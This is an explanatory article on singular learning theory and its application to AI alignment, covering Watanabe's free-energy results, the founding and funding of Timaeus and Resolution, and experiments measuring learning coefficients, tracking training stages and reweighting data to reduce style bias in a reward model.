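# Who leads research on singular learning theory for AI alignment

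## What is singular learning theory, and what did Sumio Watanabe contribute?

Singular learning theory is a branch of mathematical statistics that describes how models such as neural networks learn from data. Its creator, Sumio Watanabe, is professor emeritus at the Institute of Science Tokyo and a visiting senior researcher at RIKEN, a Japanese research institute. A small group of researchers applies the theory to AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers intend, even in situations they did not test. The group includes Daniel Murfet, Jesse Hoogland and Stan van Wingerden, who are now at Resolution, a nonprofit that launched in June 2026. It also includes Susan Wei, who is at Monash University in Australia, and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who writes on behalf of Iliad, an umbrella organisation for applied mathematics in alignment.

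### Regular and singular models

A statistical model is a family of probability distributions p(x|w), one for each value of w, a list of d numbers called the parameters. In a neural network, the parameters are the connection weights. The loss L(w) is the average of −log p(x|w) over the data source, so it is low when p(x|w) gives high probability to the data the source produces.

Ordinary training searches for one setting with a low loss, while Bayesian statistics gives every setting a probability. It starts from a prior distribution φ(w) and multiplies each setting's prior probability by the probability of the n examples seen so far under that setting. Rescaling the results to sum to one gives the posterior distribution.

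Classical theory assumes that different parameters give different distributions and that the Fisher information matrix, which measures how quickly the distribution changes as the parameter w changes, is positive in every direction. The loss is then bowl-shaped around a single best parameter, and as data accumulate the posterior approaches a Gaussian that narrows around that point. Statisticians call models that meet both assumptions regular and all others singular.

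Neural networks are singular because different weights can produce the same function. If the connection leading out of a unit has weight zero, the weights leading into that unit can take any value without affecting the output. For the common ReLU unit, which passes on positive inputs and replaces negative ones with zero, doubling the incoming weights and halving the outgoing ones also leaves the output unchanged. Mixture models, hidden Markov models and Boltzmann machines have similar redundancies. More generally, Watanabe (2012) wrote in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* that a model built to extract hidden structure naturally becomes singular.

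Treating equivalent parameters as a single point does not repair the classical theory. Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework*, notes that the neighbourhood of a singular point in the merged space generally has infinite dimension. Murfet addressed a version of this idea in an interview with Daniel Filan on the AXRP podcast, *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. He said that redundancy would be a boring technicality if it were only a rescaling that works the same way everywhere. It matters because different regions of parameter space have different kinds and amounts of redundancy.

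### Watanabe's career and the early papers

Watanabe, born in Japan in 1959, studied physics at Tokyo and mathematical science at Kyoto, then joined Ricoh as a researcher in 1987. According to the curriculum vitae on Watanabe's website, Watanabe received a doctorate in engineering from the Tokyo Institute of Technology in 1993, then worked at Gifu University before moving in 1997 to the Tokyo Institute of Technology, now the Institute of Science Tokyo. Watanabe became a full professor there in 2001, received the Ichimura Prize for Science in 2006 and retired in 2024.

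Watanabe proved the central theorem in 1999. *Algebraic Analysis for Singular Statistical Estimation* (1999) and *Algebraic Analysis for Non-Regular Learning Machines* establish how well a singular model accounts for its data as the sample grows, and show how to compute the answer with algebraic geometry. Japanese government grants supported the work from early on. The second paper acknowledges one, and the grants database NRID lists further projects under Watanabe's direction between 2003 and 2009. KAKEN's *2000 Fiscal Year Annual Research Report* presents the research as Watanabe's own creation and not an import from abroad. That is a grant-holder's account, but Murfet similarly told Filan that, as far as he knew, only Watanabe and collaborators had ever really studied how Bayesian learning proceeds in singular models.

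Watanabe's 2009 book, *Algebraic geometry and statistical learning theory*, sets out the whole theory, and his later papers cite it for the proofs.

### The free energy formula

The quantity at the centre of the theory is the free energy, minus the log of the probability that the model and its prior together assign to the data:

F = −log ∫ p(X₁|w) ⋯ p(Xₙ|w) φ(w) dw

Statisticians choose between models by comparing this number, and lower is better. For regular models, a well-known approximation called the Bayesian information criterion (BIC) takes F to be about n times the lowest loss plus (d/2) log n, so each parameter adds half of log n. Watanabe found the term that replaces d/2 when the model is singular.

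The excess loss K(w) is the amount by which L(w) exceeds its minimum. With n examples, we cannot yet distinguish the best parameters from those with K(w) below roughly 1/n. The free energy therefore depends on how much of the prior lies where K(w) is less than some ε, and on how fast that volume shrinks as ε goes to zero. In a d-dimensional bowl, it shrinks in proportion to ε^(d/2).

Near a singularity no bowl approximates K, and the volume is hard to calculate directly. Watanabe's solution was a theorem that Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964, the resolution of singularities. It guarantees a change of coordinates w = g(u), made up of finitely many patches, after which K is a plain product of even powers:

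K(g(u)) = u₁^(2k₁) u₂^(2k₂) ⋯ u_d^(2k_d)

The change of coordinates stretches volume by different amounts in different places. Multiplying the prior by this stretching factor gives a positive function times |u₁^(h₁) ⋯ u_d^(h_d)|.

The volume is now an integral over separate variables, and only the exponents affect how fast it shrinks. Each coordinate gives a ratio (hⱼ + 1)/(2kⱼ). The smallest ratio over all coordinates and patches is the learning coefficient λ, which algebraic geometers call the real log canonical threshold. The multiplicity m is the largest number of coordinates in one patch that share this ratio. The volume shrinks like ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1), and λ and m are the same for every resolution.

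Setting ε = 1/n and taking minus the log gives the shape of the result. If some parameter reproduces the data source exactly (the "realizable" case), and S is the entropy of the source, the expected free energy is

nS + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a bounded term.

The volume argument leaves out the random error of a finite sample. Watanabe (2022) explains in *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* that the usual way of normalising that error gives 0/0 at the best parameters. Hironaka's coordinates solve this problem as well, because the factor that makes both terms zero cancels.

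In a regular model, λ = d/2 and m = 1, and the formula reduces to BIC. In a singular model whose prior is positive at the degenerate points, λ is less than d/2. λ also determines how far the expected loss on a new example exceeds the best possible loss. The excess is about λ/n, because the expected loss equals the increase in free energy when one example is added.

### Two parameters, two answers

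For K = w₁² + w₂², the region where K < ε is a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. The resolution gives the same answer. Substituting w₁ = u₁ and w₂ = u₁u₂ turns K into u₁²(1 + u₂²) and scales volume by |u₁|, so k₁ = 1 and h₁ = 1. The ratio is therefore (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and m = 1.

Another example, which *Math for AI safety* (2026) also uses, is K = w₁²w₂² with w₁ and w₂ each between −1 and 1. The best parameters form a cross made up of the two axes. K is already a product, with k = (1, 1) and h = (0, 0), so both ratios are 1/2. This gives λ = 1/2 and m = 2.

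With a uniform prior on the square and ε = 0.0001, the disc contains about 0.008% of the prior, while the region around the cross contains about 5.6%, roughly 700 times as much. BIC would penalize both models equally because each has two parameters.

Murfet informally describes λ as half the number of squares in the loss. If a model has ten parameters and its loss near the minimum is a sum of eight squares, two directions are free and λ = 4. This works in simple cases but not in general, as a small network from Watanabe's early paper shows. The network computes a·tanh(bx) + c·tanh(dx), and the true function is zero. It can produce zero with both outer weights at zero, with both inner weights at zero, or with two units that cancel each other. Near the origin the loss behaves like (ab + cd)² + (ab³ + cd³)², and resolving this singularity gives λ = 2/3, which is not half of any whole number.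 A regular model with four parameters would have λ = 2. Since the excess error is about λ/n, the regular model would need three times as much data to predict equally well.

### Phase transitions

A large model has many regions of fairly good parameters, each with its own lowest loss L and its own λ. Watanabe splits the prior into one piece per region. Each piece has a local free energy of about nL + λ log n, and its share of the posterior is proportional to the exponential of minus that number, so nearly all of the posterior lies in the region with the smallest local free energy. *Patterning* (2026) calls this principle "internal model selection".

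The balance between the two terms shifts as data accumulate, because n grows much faster than log n. Suppose region A is simple but slightly wrong, with an excess loss of 0.01 and λ = 2, and region B is exactly right but complex, with no excess loss and λ = 10. Leaving out the part of the free energy that both share:

| Examples n | Region A: 0.01n + 2 log n | Region B: 10 log n |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 24 | 69 |
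| 7,100 | 89 | 89 |
| 100,000 | 1,023 | 115 |

With a thousand examples, A has nearly all the posterior probability. The two regions are equally probable near 7,100 examples, and the odds shift abruptly around that point, from about 80 to 1 for A at 6,600 examples to about 90 to 1 for B at 7,600. This shift is a phase transition. The 2000 grant report already contains this idea, in a proof that Bayesian learning selects suitable singularities as the sample grows when the truth lies outside the model. In mixture models, changing a setting of the prior can also trigger a phase transition by moving the posterior to a distant region.

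Watanabe warns that the region with the lowest free energy may not predict best, and this happens in this example. A posterior confined to A would have an expected excess loss of about 0.01 + 2/n, and one confined to B about 10/n, so B predicts better above 800 examples. Between 800 and 7,100 examples, Bayesian learning stays with A, which is simpler but predicts worse.

The calculation also drops every term smaller than log n. Murfet conceded to Filan that these terms could in principle prevent the jumps in real systems, even small ones, so experiments are needed to determine whether the jumps occur.

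### WAIC and WBIC

λ depends on the true distribution, which is unknown in applications. Watanabe's two criteria can be computed without knowing it, using only the training data and samples from the posterior.

Watanabe (2010), in *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion*, addresses how to estimate a model's loss on new data. The older Akaike criterion adds a penalty of d/n to the training loss, which is wrong for singular models. The widely applicable information criterion (WAIC) instead adds the variance of each training example's log probability across the posterior, averaged over the examples. The paper proved that for large samples WAIC agrees with leave-one-out cross-validation, in which one predicts each example from all the others.

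The same paper showed a weakness in both methods. The true excess error and its estimate add up to about 2λ/n, a fixed number, so when one is unusually high, the other is unusually low. A sample that leads to an unusually large error therefore tends to produce an estimate that is too low.

WBIC, from the 2012 paper, estimates the free energy. It averages n times the training loss over a flattened posterior, in which every log likelihood is multiplied by an "inverse temperature" of 1/log n (about 0.14 for a thousand examples). An inverse temperature of 0 would give the prior, and 1 would give the ordinary posterior. At some value between them, the average equals the free energy exactly, and Watanabe proved that this value approaches 1/log n as n grows. WBIC therefore needs only one round of sampling, and *Investigation of the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (2015) singles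 out this reduced computation as its attraction. WBIC matches the free energy only in the terms down to log n. Later methods for estimating λ in real networks build on the same flattened averaging.

A second book, *Mathematical Theory of Bayesian Statistics*, followed in 2018. The 2024 review closes with some remarks on what singularities mean for alignment.

### What the theorems assume

The proofs assume independent examples, a bounded set of parameters and an analytic loss function, meaning one that equals its own power series near each point. They also assume that the variance of the log likelihood ratio between the best parameters and any others is at most a fixed multiple of the excess loss. This condition always holds if the model is regular or can reproduce the source of the data exactly. Otherwise it can fail, and Watanabe notes that the free energy may then follow a different formula.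 No language model reproduces the source of human text exactly, so the condition has to be justified separately for language models.

This advantage also depends on the prior. Jeffreys' prior, a standard "objective" choice, is zero at the singularities and raises λ to at least d/2, which eliminates the advantage.

All the formulas describe the limit as the sample size n grows while the model stays fixed. Watanabe remarks that for a deep network even a huge sample is far from infinite.

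The theory's results describe Bayesian learning, which averages over the whole posterior. In singular models, choosing the single parameter that best fits the training data gives a larger error than averaging, so a small λ does not guarantee that this method will predict well. Engineers train neural networks by gradient descent, which adjusts a single set of parameters step by step and never computes a posterior. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) treats the link between the theory and stages in gradient descent training as a conjecture, and *Math for AI safety* lists whether the geometry predicts which solutions gradient descent finds as a central open question.

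## Who brought the theory to alignment, and who leads and funds the work now?

Efforts to apply Watanabe's theory to AI alignment began at the University of Melbourne, where Daniel Murfet and Susan Wei worked. Timaeus, a small nonprofit dedicated to this work, was founded in 2023. Most of its leaders have since moved to Resolution, a much larger organisation where singular learning theory is one of several lines of research.

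### Murfet and Wei in Melbourne

Murfet trained as an algebraic geometer and worked on mathematical physics and logic before taking up machine learning. He came to it through linear logic, a system that tracks how often a proof uses each assumption. Proofs in such systems correspond to computer programs, and Murfet began to ask what it would mean to learn a program from data instead of building it by rules. He and several collaborators found a way to treat programs for a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, as singularities of a function. Two programs that compute the same thing in different ways become minima with different geometry, and their learning coefficients can differ. This gave Murfet a reason to think that geometry could show how a neural network computes its answers as well as what they are.

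AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, helped make the question seem urgent to Murfet. He noticed that its neural network still played very well with the search procedure switched off, which suggested that much of what looks like reasoning might be perception. He also began to think that a machine might one day reproduce his whole research career in seconds, and he lost some of his interest in his pure mathematics.

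The other was a paper from the Chinese company Baidu, which he remembers reading in 2019. It showed that the error of neural networks falls predictably as they grow and train on more data. Murfet thought that if these "scaling laws" held, larger networks might reach human-level reasoning. He had opened Watanabe's 2009 book years earlier and understood almost nothing, but now he went back to it. He has since called it one of the two books that most influenced him as a mathematician.

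At first his interest was scientific. He compared the theory's relation to AI with that of thermodynamics to the steam engine. He became concerned about safety later, partly through his student Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and partly through a 2020 essay on scaling by the writer Gwern. Most of the mathematicians he knew in Melbourne thought deep learning was a fad.

Wei brought expertise in statistics. Wei and Murfet are both authors on three of the four research papers that Timaeus listed in its first progress update, in February 2024. One of the three introduced a method for estimating the local learning coefficient, the learning coefficient near one particular trained network. Its first author, Edmund Lau, was a doctoral student at Melbourne. The university group had finished most or all of the work on this paper and one other before Timaeus existed. Wei is now at Monash and is not a founder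 of Resolution.

### The Berkeley summit and the founding of Timaeus

The researchers first gathered a wider audience at a two-week summit in Berkeley, California, in 2023. Lin (2023) announced it in *Singular Learning Theory and Alignment Summit 2023* as a free event running from 19 June to 1 July. Tutorials in the first week covered the theory and the related statistical physics, and outlined how to apply them to alignment. The Topos Institute, a mathematical research institute, hosted the tutorials and streamed them live. The second week was for research talks. Lin thought that major progress on alignment would probably require breakthroughs in understanding what networks know and compute, but did not expect this understanding to solve alignment by itself.

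Planning for Timaeus began the same month, and its founders announced it in October. Timaeus had a core team of three:

- Jesse Hoogland, the executive director, has a master's degree in theoretical physics from the University of Amsterdam and had co-founded a health technology startup. Hoogland then trained in MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, under Evan Hubinger, and worked as a research assistant in David Krueger's lab.
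- Stan van Wingerden, who ran operations and finances, has the same degree from the same university and had been chief technology officer of an algorithmic trading firm.
- Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who was responsible for strategy and outreach, was a doctoral student at University College London with a background in mathematics.

Murfet had set the research agenda but kept his university post. Wei was on a list of active collaborators, with a note that being listed did not imply agreement with Timaeus's views. Hubinger and David "Davidad" Dalrymple were the advisers.

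The founders thought AI safety was short of senior researchers and mentors. They hoped singular learning theory would attract established mathematicians and physicists, who could recognise in it problems from their own fields. So they spent much of their first months on events, including a retreat in Amsterdam, a hackathon in Melbourne and a week-long conference in Oxford that brought academics from Spain, the Netherlands, Australia and Japan.

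The leaders' jobs changed as Timaeus grew. Hoogland remained executive director and also led several research projects, according to MATS's *Jesse Hoogland*. Murfet gave up tenure to join the staff. By January 2026 he was director of research and managed the research scientists, while van Wingerden was director of engineering and managed the research engineers. Gietelink Oldenziel, who now writes on behalf of Iliad, is not among Resolution's founders.

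### How Timaeus paid for its work

Timaeus started with $142,000 from Manifund, a website through which donors and grantmakers support individual projects. The main backers were Ryan Kidd, Rachel Weinberg, Marcus Abramovitch and Hubinger, who had supervised Hoogland and was advising Timaeus. Ashgro, Timaeus's fiscal sponsor, held the money and provided the legal framework.

By February 2024 Timaeus had six people and enough money to last until October. It paid well below the usual rates in AI safety and warned that it would eventually lose good researchers as a result. It most lacked senior people who could lead projects, the same shortage it had hoped to relieve across the field. It returned to Manifund with a proposal, *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, which asked for enough to extend its funding from six months to about a year.

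Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work since renamed Coefficient Giving, began supporting Timaeus in January 2025. Good Ventures' *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* (2025) records two grants, totalling $1,557,000, made on Open Philanthropy's recommendation. A month later, Timaeus put its 2025 funding at around $2.5 million. If both grants were entirely for 2025, they made up about three-fifths of that total. Timaeus did not name the sources of the rest in that update.

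| Date | Recipient | Funder | Amount | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Timaeus | Manifund donors | $142,000 | 4 |
| January 2025 | Timaeus | Open Philanthropy | $1,557,000 | 8 |
| All of 2025 | Timaeus | All funders | About $2.5 million | 8, with up to 12 planned |
| July 2026 | Resolution | Coefficient Giving | $108 million, plus up to $52 million | 40 to 80 planned |

Even with this money, Timaeus could offer little security. In early 2025 it advertised full-time posts at $70,000 to $140,000 a year and expected to settle in either Berkeley or London within six months. A year later it was still remote, with hubs in Berkeley, Melbourne and London. Its January 2026 vacancies were for contractors at $50 to $100 an hour, on grants of six months to a year, and it could not promise to keep anyone longer without more funding.

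### From Sequent to Resolution

Timaeus had by then been working with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. They had begun two joint projects by February 2025. One studied whether the theory could distinguish test scores a model achieves by memorising from those it achieves by generalising. The other studied how far a model's weights can be compressed, which affects how easily a thief could copy them. Resolution's founders say that working together was one of their main reasons for joining forces.

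They launched the new nonprofit in June 2026 under the name Sequent. Four of the seven founders came from Timaeus: Murfet, Hoogland, van Wingerden and Marco Cozzi. The other three came from AISI. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, had previously worked at Google Brain, OpenAI and DeepMind, and had helped establish the now standard method of training language models on human ratings of their answers. Irving told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that the reason for leaving AISI was a family move back to the United States. Jacob Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts came from the institute's Alignment Team. According to MATS, Holness-Tofts had run strategy and operations for the Alignment Project, a £30 million programme that funded outside research.

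The name lasted two weeks. Irving explained in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* that a friend and former colleague had launched a formal verification startup called Sequent about a month earlier. The new name, Resolution, refers both to a method of generating proofs in logic and to Hironaka's resolution of singularities.

Timaeus's leaders and some of its researchers joined Resolution, but it is unclear from the launch announcement whether Timaeus itself would merge, close or continue as a legal body. Its name was still in use in July 2026, when an account called Timaeus on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, had 15 members and was still adding models.

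Resolution plans to have the equivalent of 40 to 80 full-time staff by mid-2028. Its main office is in Berkeley, and other researchers work remotely from London, Melbourne and elsewhere. Irving is chief scientist, and a handful of research directors report to him. Each director has considerable freedom over the direction, hiring and culture of one research area. The founders call this a federated structure and hope it will preserve the focus and strong leadership of small teams. The launch announcement gives no new titles for the four founders from Timaeus.

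### The case for one large organisation

The founders argue that small theory groups have so far failed to change how companies train their most advanced models, and that time may be short. They want to automate much of the research with AI, which takes more engineering than a small nonprofit can usually afford. They also expect each research area to supply some of what others lack. For example, singular learning theory might show when to intervene during training, but it cannot determine what behaviour to aim for, and research on supervising AI systems might supply that. If superintelligence is a few years away, groups that share ideas only every six months would have time for very few such exchanges.

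Size has practical advantages too. AI companies increasingly restrict access to their strongest models and may refuse to share them with outsiders who lack serious security. One large organisation can spread the cost of that security over many projects, and it gives donors a single place to donate.

Joining an AI company would have solved some of these problems, since its staff already have the models and the security. The founders preferred independence because they could speak out more loudly if they found that alignment is very hard. They also think safety research inside the companies has narrowed to a few, mostly experimental, approaches, and that newcomers would be pressured to work on those approaches too.

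They concede that their plan has drawbacks. Experienced researchers who could found new groups are already scarce, and Resolution will try to hire them. At launch, it did not plan to take on researchers who still need substantial mentoring, so its growth could reduce opportunities for beginners. This is a change for both groups of founders, because Timaeus had set out to bring new people into the field and AISI's Alignment Team had concentrated on funding researchers elsewhere. Irving describes Resolution as a shift from building up the field towards automation.

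The founders also recognise that a large organisation attracts money more easily than smaller ones, and that it could develop the same uniformity they criticise in the companies. They propose to publish openly by default after checking for dangerous uses, share research tools where they can, and urge funders to support smaller groups. Apart from a small budget for grants to others, nothing yet binds Resolution to these plans.

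### The Coefficient Giving grant

The founders had hoped to raise between $100 million and $150 million initially. In July 2026 Resolution announced a grant of up to $160 million from Coefficient Giving. The base is $108 million, and the remaining $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the research needs. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation.

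The base alone is about 43 times Timaeus's funding for 2025, but the grant pays for Resolution's entire portfolio, not just singular learning theory. Irving listed the initial areas as learning theory, scalable oversight (using AI to help supervise AI that is too capable for people to check unaided), complexity theory, the "personas" or character traits that models acquire, agent foundations and philosophy. Singular learning theory falls under learning theory, alongside other mathematical approaches to deep learning. Resolution has not announced how it will divide the money among the areas.

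Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder at the start, though Resolution plans to raise larger sums from several sources once it can show results. For now, the researchers from Timaeus depend more on one donor than they did before. Under its earlier name, Coefficient Giving also recommended the largest grants in Timaeus's published record. Six weeks is a short time to assess a plan on this scale, although the funder already knew part of the team.

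### Teams added since the launch

The portfolio soon grew beyond the founders' specialities. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen introduced a group that also includes Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni. Agent foundations is the theoretical study of how minds form concepts, make decisions and reason about themselves and each other. The team continues a tradition from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations.

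Gillen joined with reservations. Gillen thinks work to delay or stop the race to superintelligence is generally more important than technical safety research, and worried that Resolution's automation work might help make AI more capable. Gillen's best guess is that Resolution will avoid such research, but the team does not want its joining to be taken as an endorsement of everything else there. The federated structure allows for this disagreement. The team also plans to hire interns and junior researchers later, which would reduce one of the drawbacks the founders conceded.

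In September 2026 Resolution was hiring for a new philosophy team in Berkeley to study questions such as what honesty or moral competence would mean in an AI system. The job listing, *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program*, gives salaries from $236,000 to $930,000, depending on level. In January, Timaeus based its contractors' pay on a range of $80,000 to $160,000. Paying sixty people Resolution's second-lowest salary, $346,000, would cost about $21 million a year, or roughly a fifth of the base grant, before computing costs.

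## What has the research found, and how far can it be trusted?

Researchers first learned to measure the learning coefficient λ of a trained network, then used the measurement to track training, and later to choose training data that change what a network learns. Most of the evidence comes from small models and from the group around Murfet, though a team at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) has now tested the ideas on a billion-parameter language model.

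### Measuring a trained network

The starting point was a 2020 paper, *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, in which Murfet, Wei and colleagues argued that λ is a better measure of a network's effective number of parameters than the number of weights or the flatness of the loss. Their test networks had three inputs and five units in each hidden layer. They trained each network normally, froze the early layers, and averaged predictions over many settings of the last layers, which had at most 18 weights. The averaged predictions beat those of the single trained setting, as the theory predicts. They also found that λ rises as the function being learned becomes more complex. They said the theory needed more work before it could apply directly to deep learning practice.

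Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, supplied a way to measure large networks. The local learning coefficient (LLC) is λ measured only near one trained network w\*. It is about the number of extra bits needed to halve an already small error. Their estimator is

λ̂(w\*) = nβ × [average of Lₙ(w) over sampled w − Lₙ(w\*)], with β = 1/log n,

where Lₙ is the average loss on n training examples. The samples come from the same flattened posterior as in WBIC, with an extra term that keeps them close to w\*. Their distribution is proportional to

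exp(−nβLₙ(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w\*‖²).

The team drew samples using stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which resembles ordinary training with added noise. At each step, the sampler adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on a small batch of examples, pulls them slightly back towards w\*, and adds random noise. Each step takes about as much compute as a training step.

The reason this works is easiest to see one direction at a time. If the loss rises quadratically in some direction and the pull towards w\* is weak, the samples have an average excess loss of 1/(2nβ) from that direction. Multiplying by nβ gives 1/2, which is what each parameter of a regular model adds. A direction that does not affect the loss adds nothing, and one where the loss rises as the fourth power adds 1/4. With a million examples, nβ is about 72,000. If the sampled networks' average loss is 0.001 higher than the trained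 network's, the estimate is about 72, the λ of a regular model with about 145 parameters.

Lau and colleagues checked the estimator on deep linear networks, whose units apply no nonlinear function, because the mathematician Aoyagi had recently worked out the exact λ for these networks. The estimates were accurate for networks of up to 100 million parameters. In ResNet18, an image classifier, larger training steps, smaller batches and more momentum all led to lower estimates and higher test accuracy, even though the training loss reached zero in most runs. Nobody knows the true λ of ResNet18, so only the comparison between runs is informative.

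### Watching structure form during training

Developmental interpretability studies how structure forms inside a network during training. Because a Bayesian posterior can jump between regions with different λ, Murfet proposed dividing a training run into stages at the points where the estimated LLC levels off. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried this on two small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models. George Wang led the experiments on a language model with about 3 million parameters, and Hoogland led those on a model trained to do linear regression, with about 50,000 parameters.

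The language model had two layers made up only of attention heads, components that bring information from earlier tokens (words or parts of words) to the current one. Its LLC curve gave five stages:

| Training steps | What changed in the language model |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | It learned to predict the next token from the current one |
| 900–6,500 | It learned common sequences of three or four tokens |
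| 6,500–8,500 | Some heads began to attend to the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed |
| 17,000–50,000 | The team found no significant change |

An induction head continues repeated phrases. If "the cat" appeared earlier in a text, the head helps the model predict "cat" the next time "the" appears. Other researchers had already described these heads, so the team could compare the stages it found with a known structure. The regression model also had five stages, four of them with identifiable changes. Standard measures of curvature did not show its stage boundaries clearly. Runs from other random starting points gave similar stages.

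These results are correlations, and Hoogland and colleagues left it to later work to show that changes in the landscape cause changes in the network. The results also differ from the theory's standard examples, in which λ rises as the posterior moves to more accurate regions. The estimated LLC fell in the language model's third stage and in two stages of the regression model, and the team called a full explanation an open problem.

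Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) then measured parts of a network in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*. Using the same language model, they calculated the coefficient for each of its 16 heads by varying that head's weights while holding the rest fixed. When they grouped the heads by how the coefficient changed over training, the groups matched the types they had identified from the heads' behaviour. Two induction heads had almost identical values on general text, but one had a much higher value on computer code. Disabling each head in turn supported this difference, as the head with the higher value on code mattered more for predicting punctuation and special characters.

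### Reading structure with susceptibilities

A susceptibility measures how a part of a network would respond if one kind of data became slightly more common. Garrett Baker led the paper that introduced the method for neural networks, *Structural Inference* (2025). For an attention head C and a token y in context x, the susceptibility is

χ = −Cov[φ_C, ℓ_xy − L].

The covariance is calculated across parameters sampled near the trained network. φ_C is the change in overall loss when only the weights of C vary, ℓ_xy is the loss on that one token, and L is the average loss. The formula comes from statistical physics, where a system's natural fluctuations show how it would respond to a small push. Researchers can therefore use it to predict the effect of changing the data without having to retrain the network.

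Computing this for many tokens and every head gives a table of numbers, and standard statistical methods can find the main patterns in it. In the 3-million-parameter language model, one of these patterns linked repeated phrases in the data to the heads that form the induction circuit.

In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) applied the method to Pythia-14M, a public language model with 14 million parameters. They computed susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in context and found 510 clusters, most of which are easy to describe. For example, asterisks that mean multiplication fall into different clusters from asterisks used for formatting. Half of the clusters matched features found by sparse autoencoders, which are widely used to break a network's internal activity into simpler parts. The features came from a larger model, Pythia-70M, so the match is unlikely to reflect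 quirks of a single network. It is unclear whether the other half are structures that autoencoders miss or artefacts of the method. The clusters also remained coherent in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

### Steering what a network learns

Patterning runs this calculation in reverse. If a small change dh in the data changes the measured structure by dμ = χ dh, a researcher who wants a particular dμ can solve for dh. The smallest suitable change is dh = χ⁺ dμ, where χ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of χ, a form of inverse that exists for any matrix. George Wang and Murfet tested the idea in *Patterning*.

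In the first test, they retrained the small language model with different weights on the tokens most closely tied to the induction circuit. Ignoring those tokens almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming. Weighting them four times as heavily made the heads form earlier, and the models often had three induction heads instead of one or two. This is a fairly easy test, because one might expect a model trained on fewer repeated phrases to be worse at continuing them.

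In a second, harder test, transformers learned to judge whether strings of brackets were correctly formed, from data that fit two rules equally well. One rule requires proper nesting, and the other only requires equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The researchers left strings such as "))((" out of training and used them to check which rule a model had learned. Accuracy on these strings is near 1 for a model that learned nesting and near 0 for one that learned counting. Across 100 models trained on the original data, the average accuracy was 0.31. Wang and Murfet then used susceptibilities to find training examples that should raise the LLC of one rule more than the other. Adding strings that are almost nested made all 100 new models learn to count, with an average accuracy of 0.004. Adding strings with almost equal numbers of opening and closing brackets raised the average to 0.497.

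The second of these changes worked, but not as predicted. It was meant to raise the LLC of the counting solution, but it lowered the LLC of both solutions, nesting more than counting. The gap between them therefore moved in the intended direction, although the prediction for each solution was wrong. The authors suggest that the change in the data was too large for a linear approximation to be accurate.

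### A trial on a biased reward model

In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) applied the method to a practical problem with reward models, which score answers so that developers can train a chatbot to produce better ones. These models often give high scores to long or heavily formatted answers, whether or not they are correct. The researchers trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model with 9 billion parameters, then calculated a new weight for each of 74,508 training comparisons and trained it again. About 5% of the weights were negative, and for those pairs the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers.

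| Test | Original | After patterning |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench Easy: style favours the correct answer | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| RM-Bench Normal: both answers have the same style | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| RM-Bench Hard: style favours the wrong answer | 42.4% | 56.6% |
| RM-Bench overall | 66.9% | 66.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4% | 76.0% |

The gap between Easy and Hard fell from 45 points to 17, so the new model relies much less on style. It is no more accurate overall, because it lost as much on Easy as it gained on Hard. Hard accuracy rose from 30% to 66% on chat questions but stayed at 29% on code. On safety questions that a model should answer rather than refuse, Easy accuracy fell from 96% to 52%, about the same as guessing. The team traced most of this drop to a small group of training pairs and confirmed the cause by experiment. A more detailed target then improved overall accuracy by 1.7 points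 but lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.3 points.

The reported gain on Hard was up to 13.2 points for SteerRM, the closest rival method, and 14.2 for patterning, but the two were tested on different reward models. Simple reweighting by answer length did far worse than patterning. The patterning weights also reduced bias in the 2-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, and to some extent in Llama 3.1 8B, which is from another company.

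The main weakness is the evaluation. The team calculated the weights from losses on RM-Bench and then measured success on the same benchmark. It also consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing its settings, so neither benchmark is a fully independent test.

### An outside test on a billion-parameter model

In November 2026, Ji, Wang and Sun at UCLA compared the theory's measurements with mechanistic interpretability, which identifies the parts of a network that perform a computation and tests them by intervening. Their paper, *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, studies how Pythia-1B completes nested brackets. They examined all 144 of the model's attention heads and feed-forward blocks at 154 points in training.

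They first identified the circuit, which has 26 components, without using the theory. To do this, they disabled components one at a time, trained simple probes to read the state of the brackets from the network's activity, and traced effects along particular paths. Removing the directions that represent the stack of open brackets cut accuracy from 61% to 15%, while removing the same number of random directions had almost no effect.

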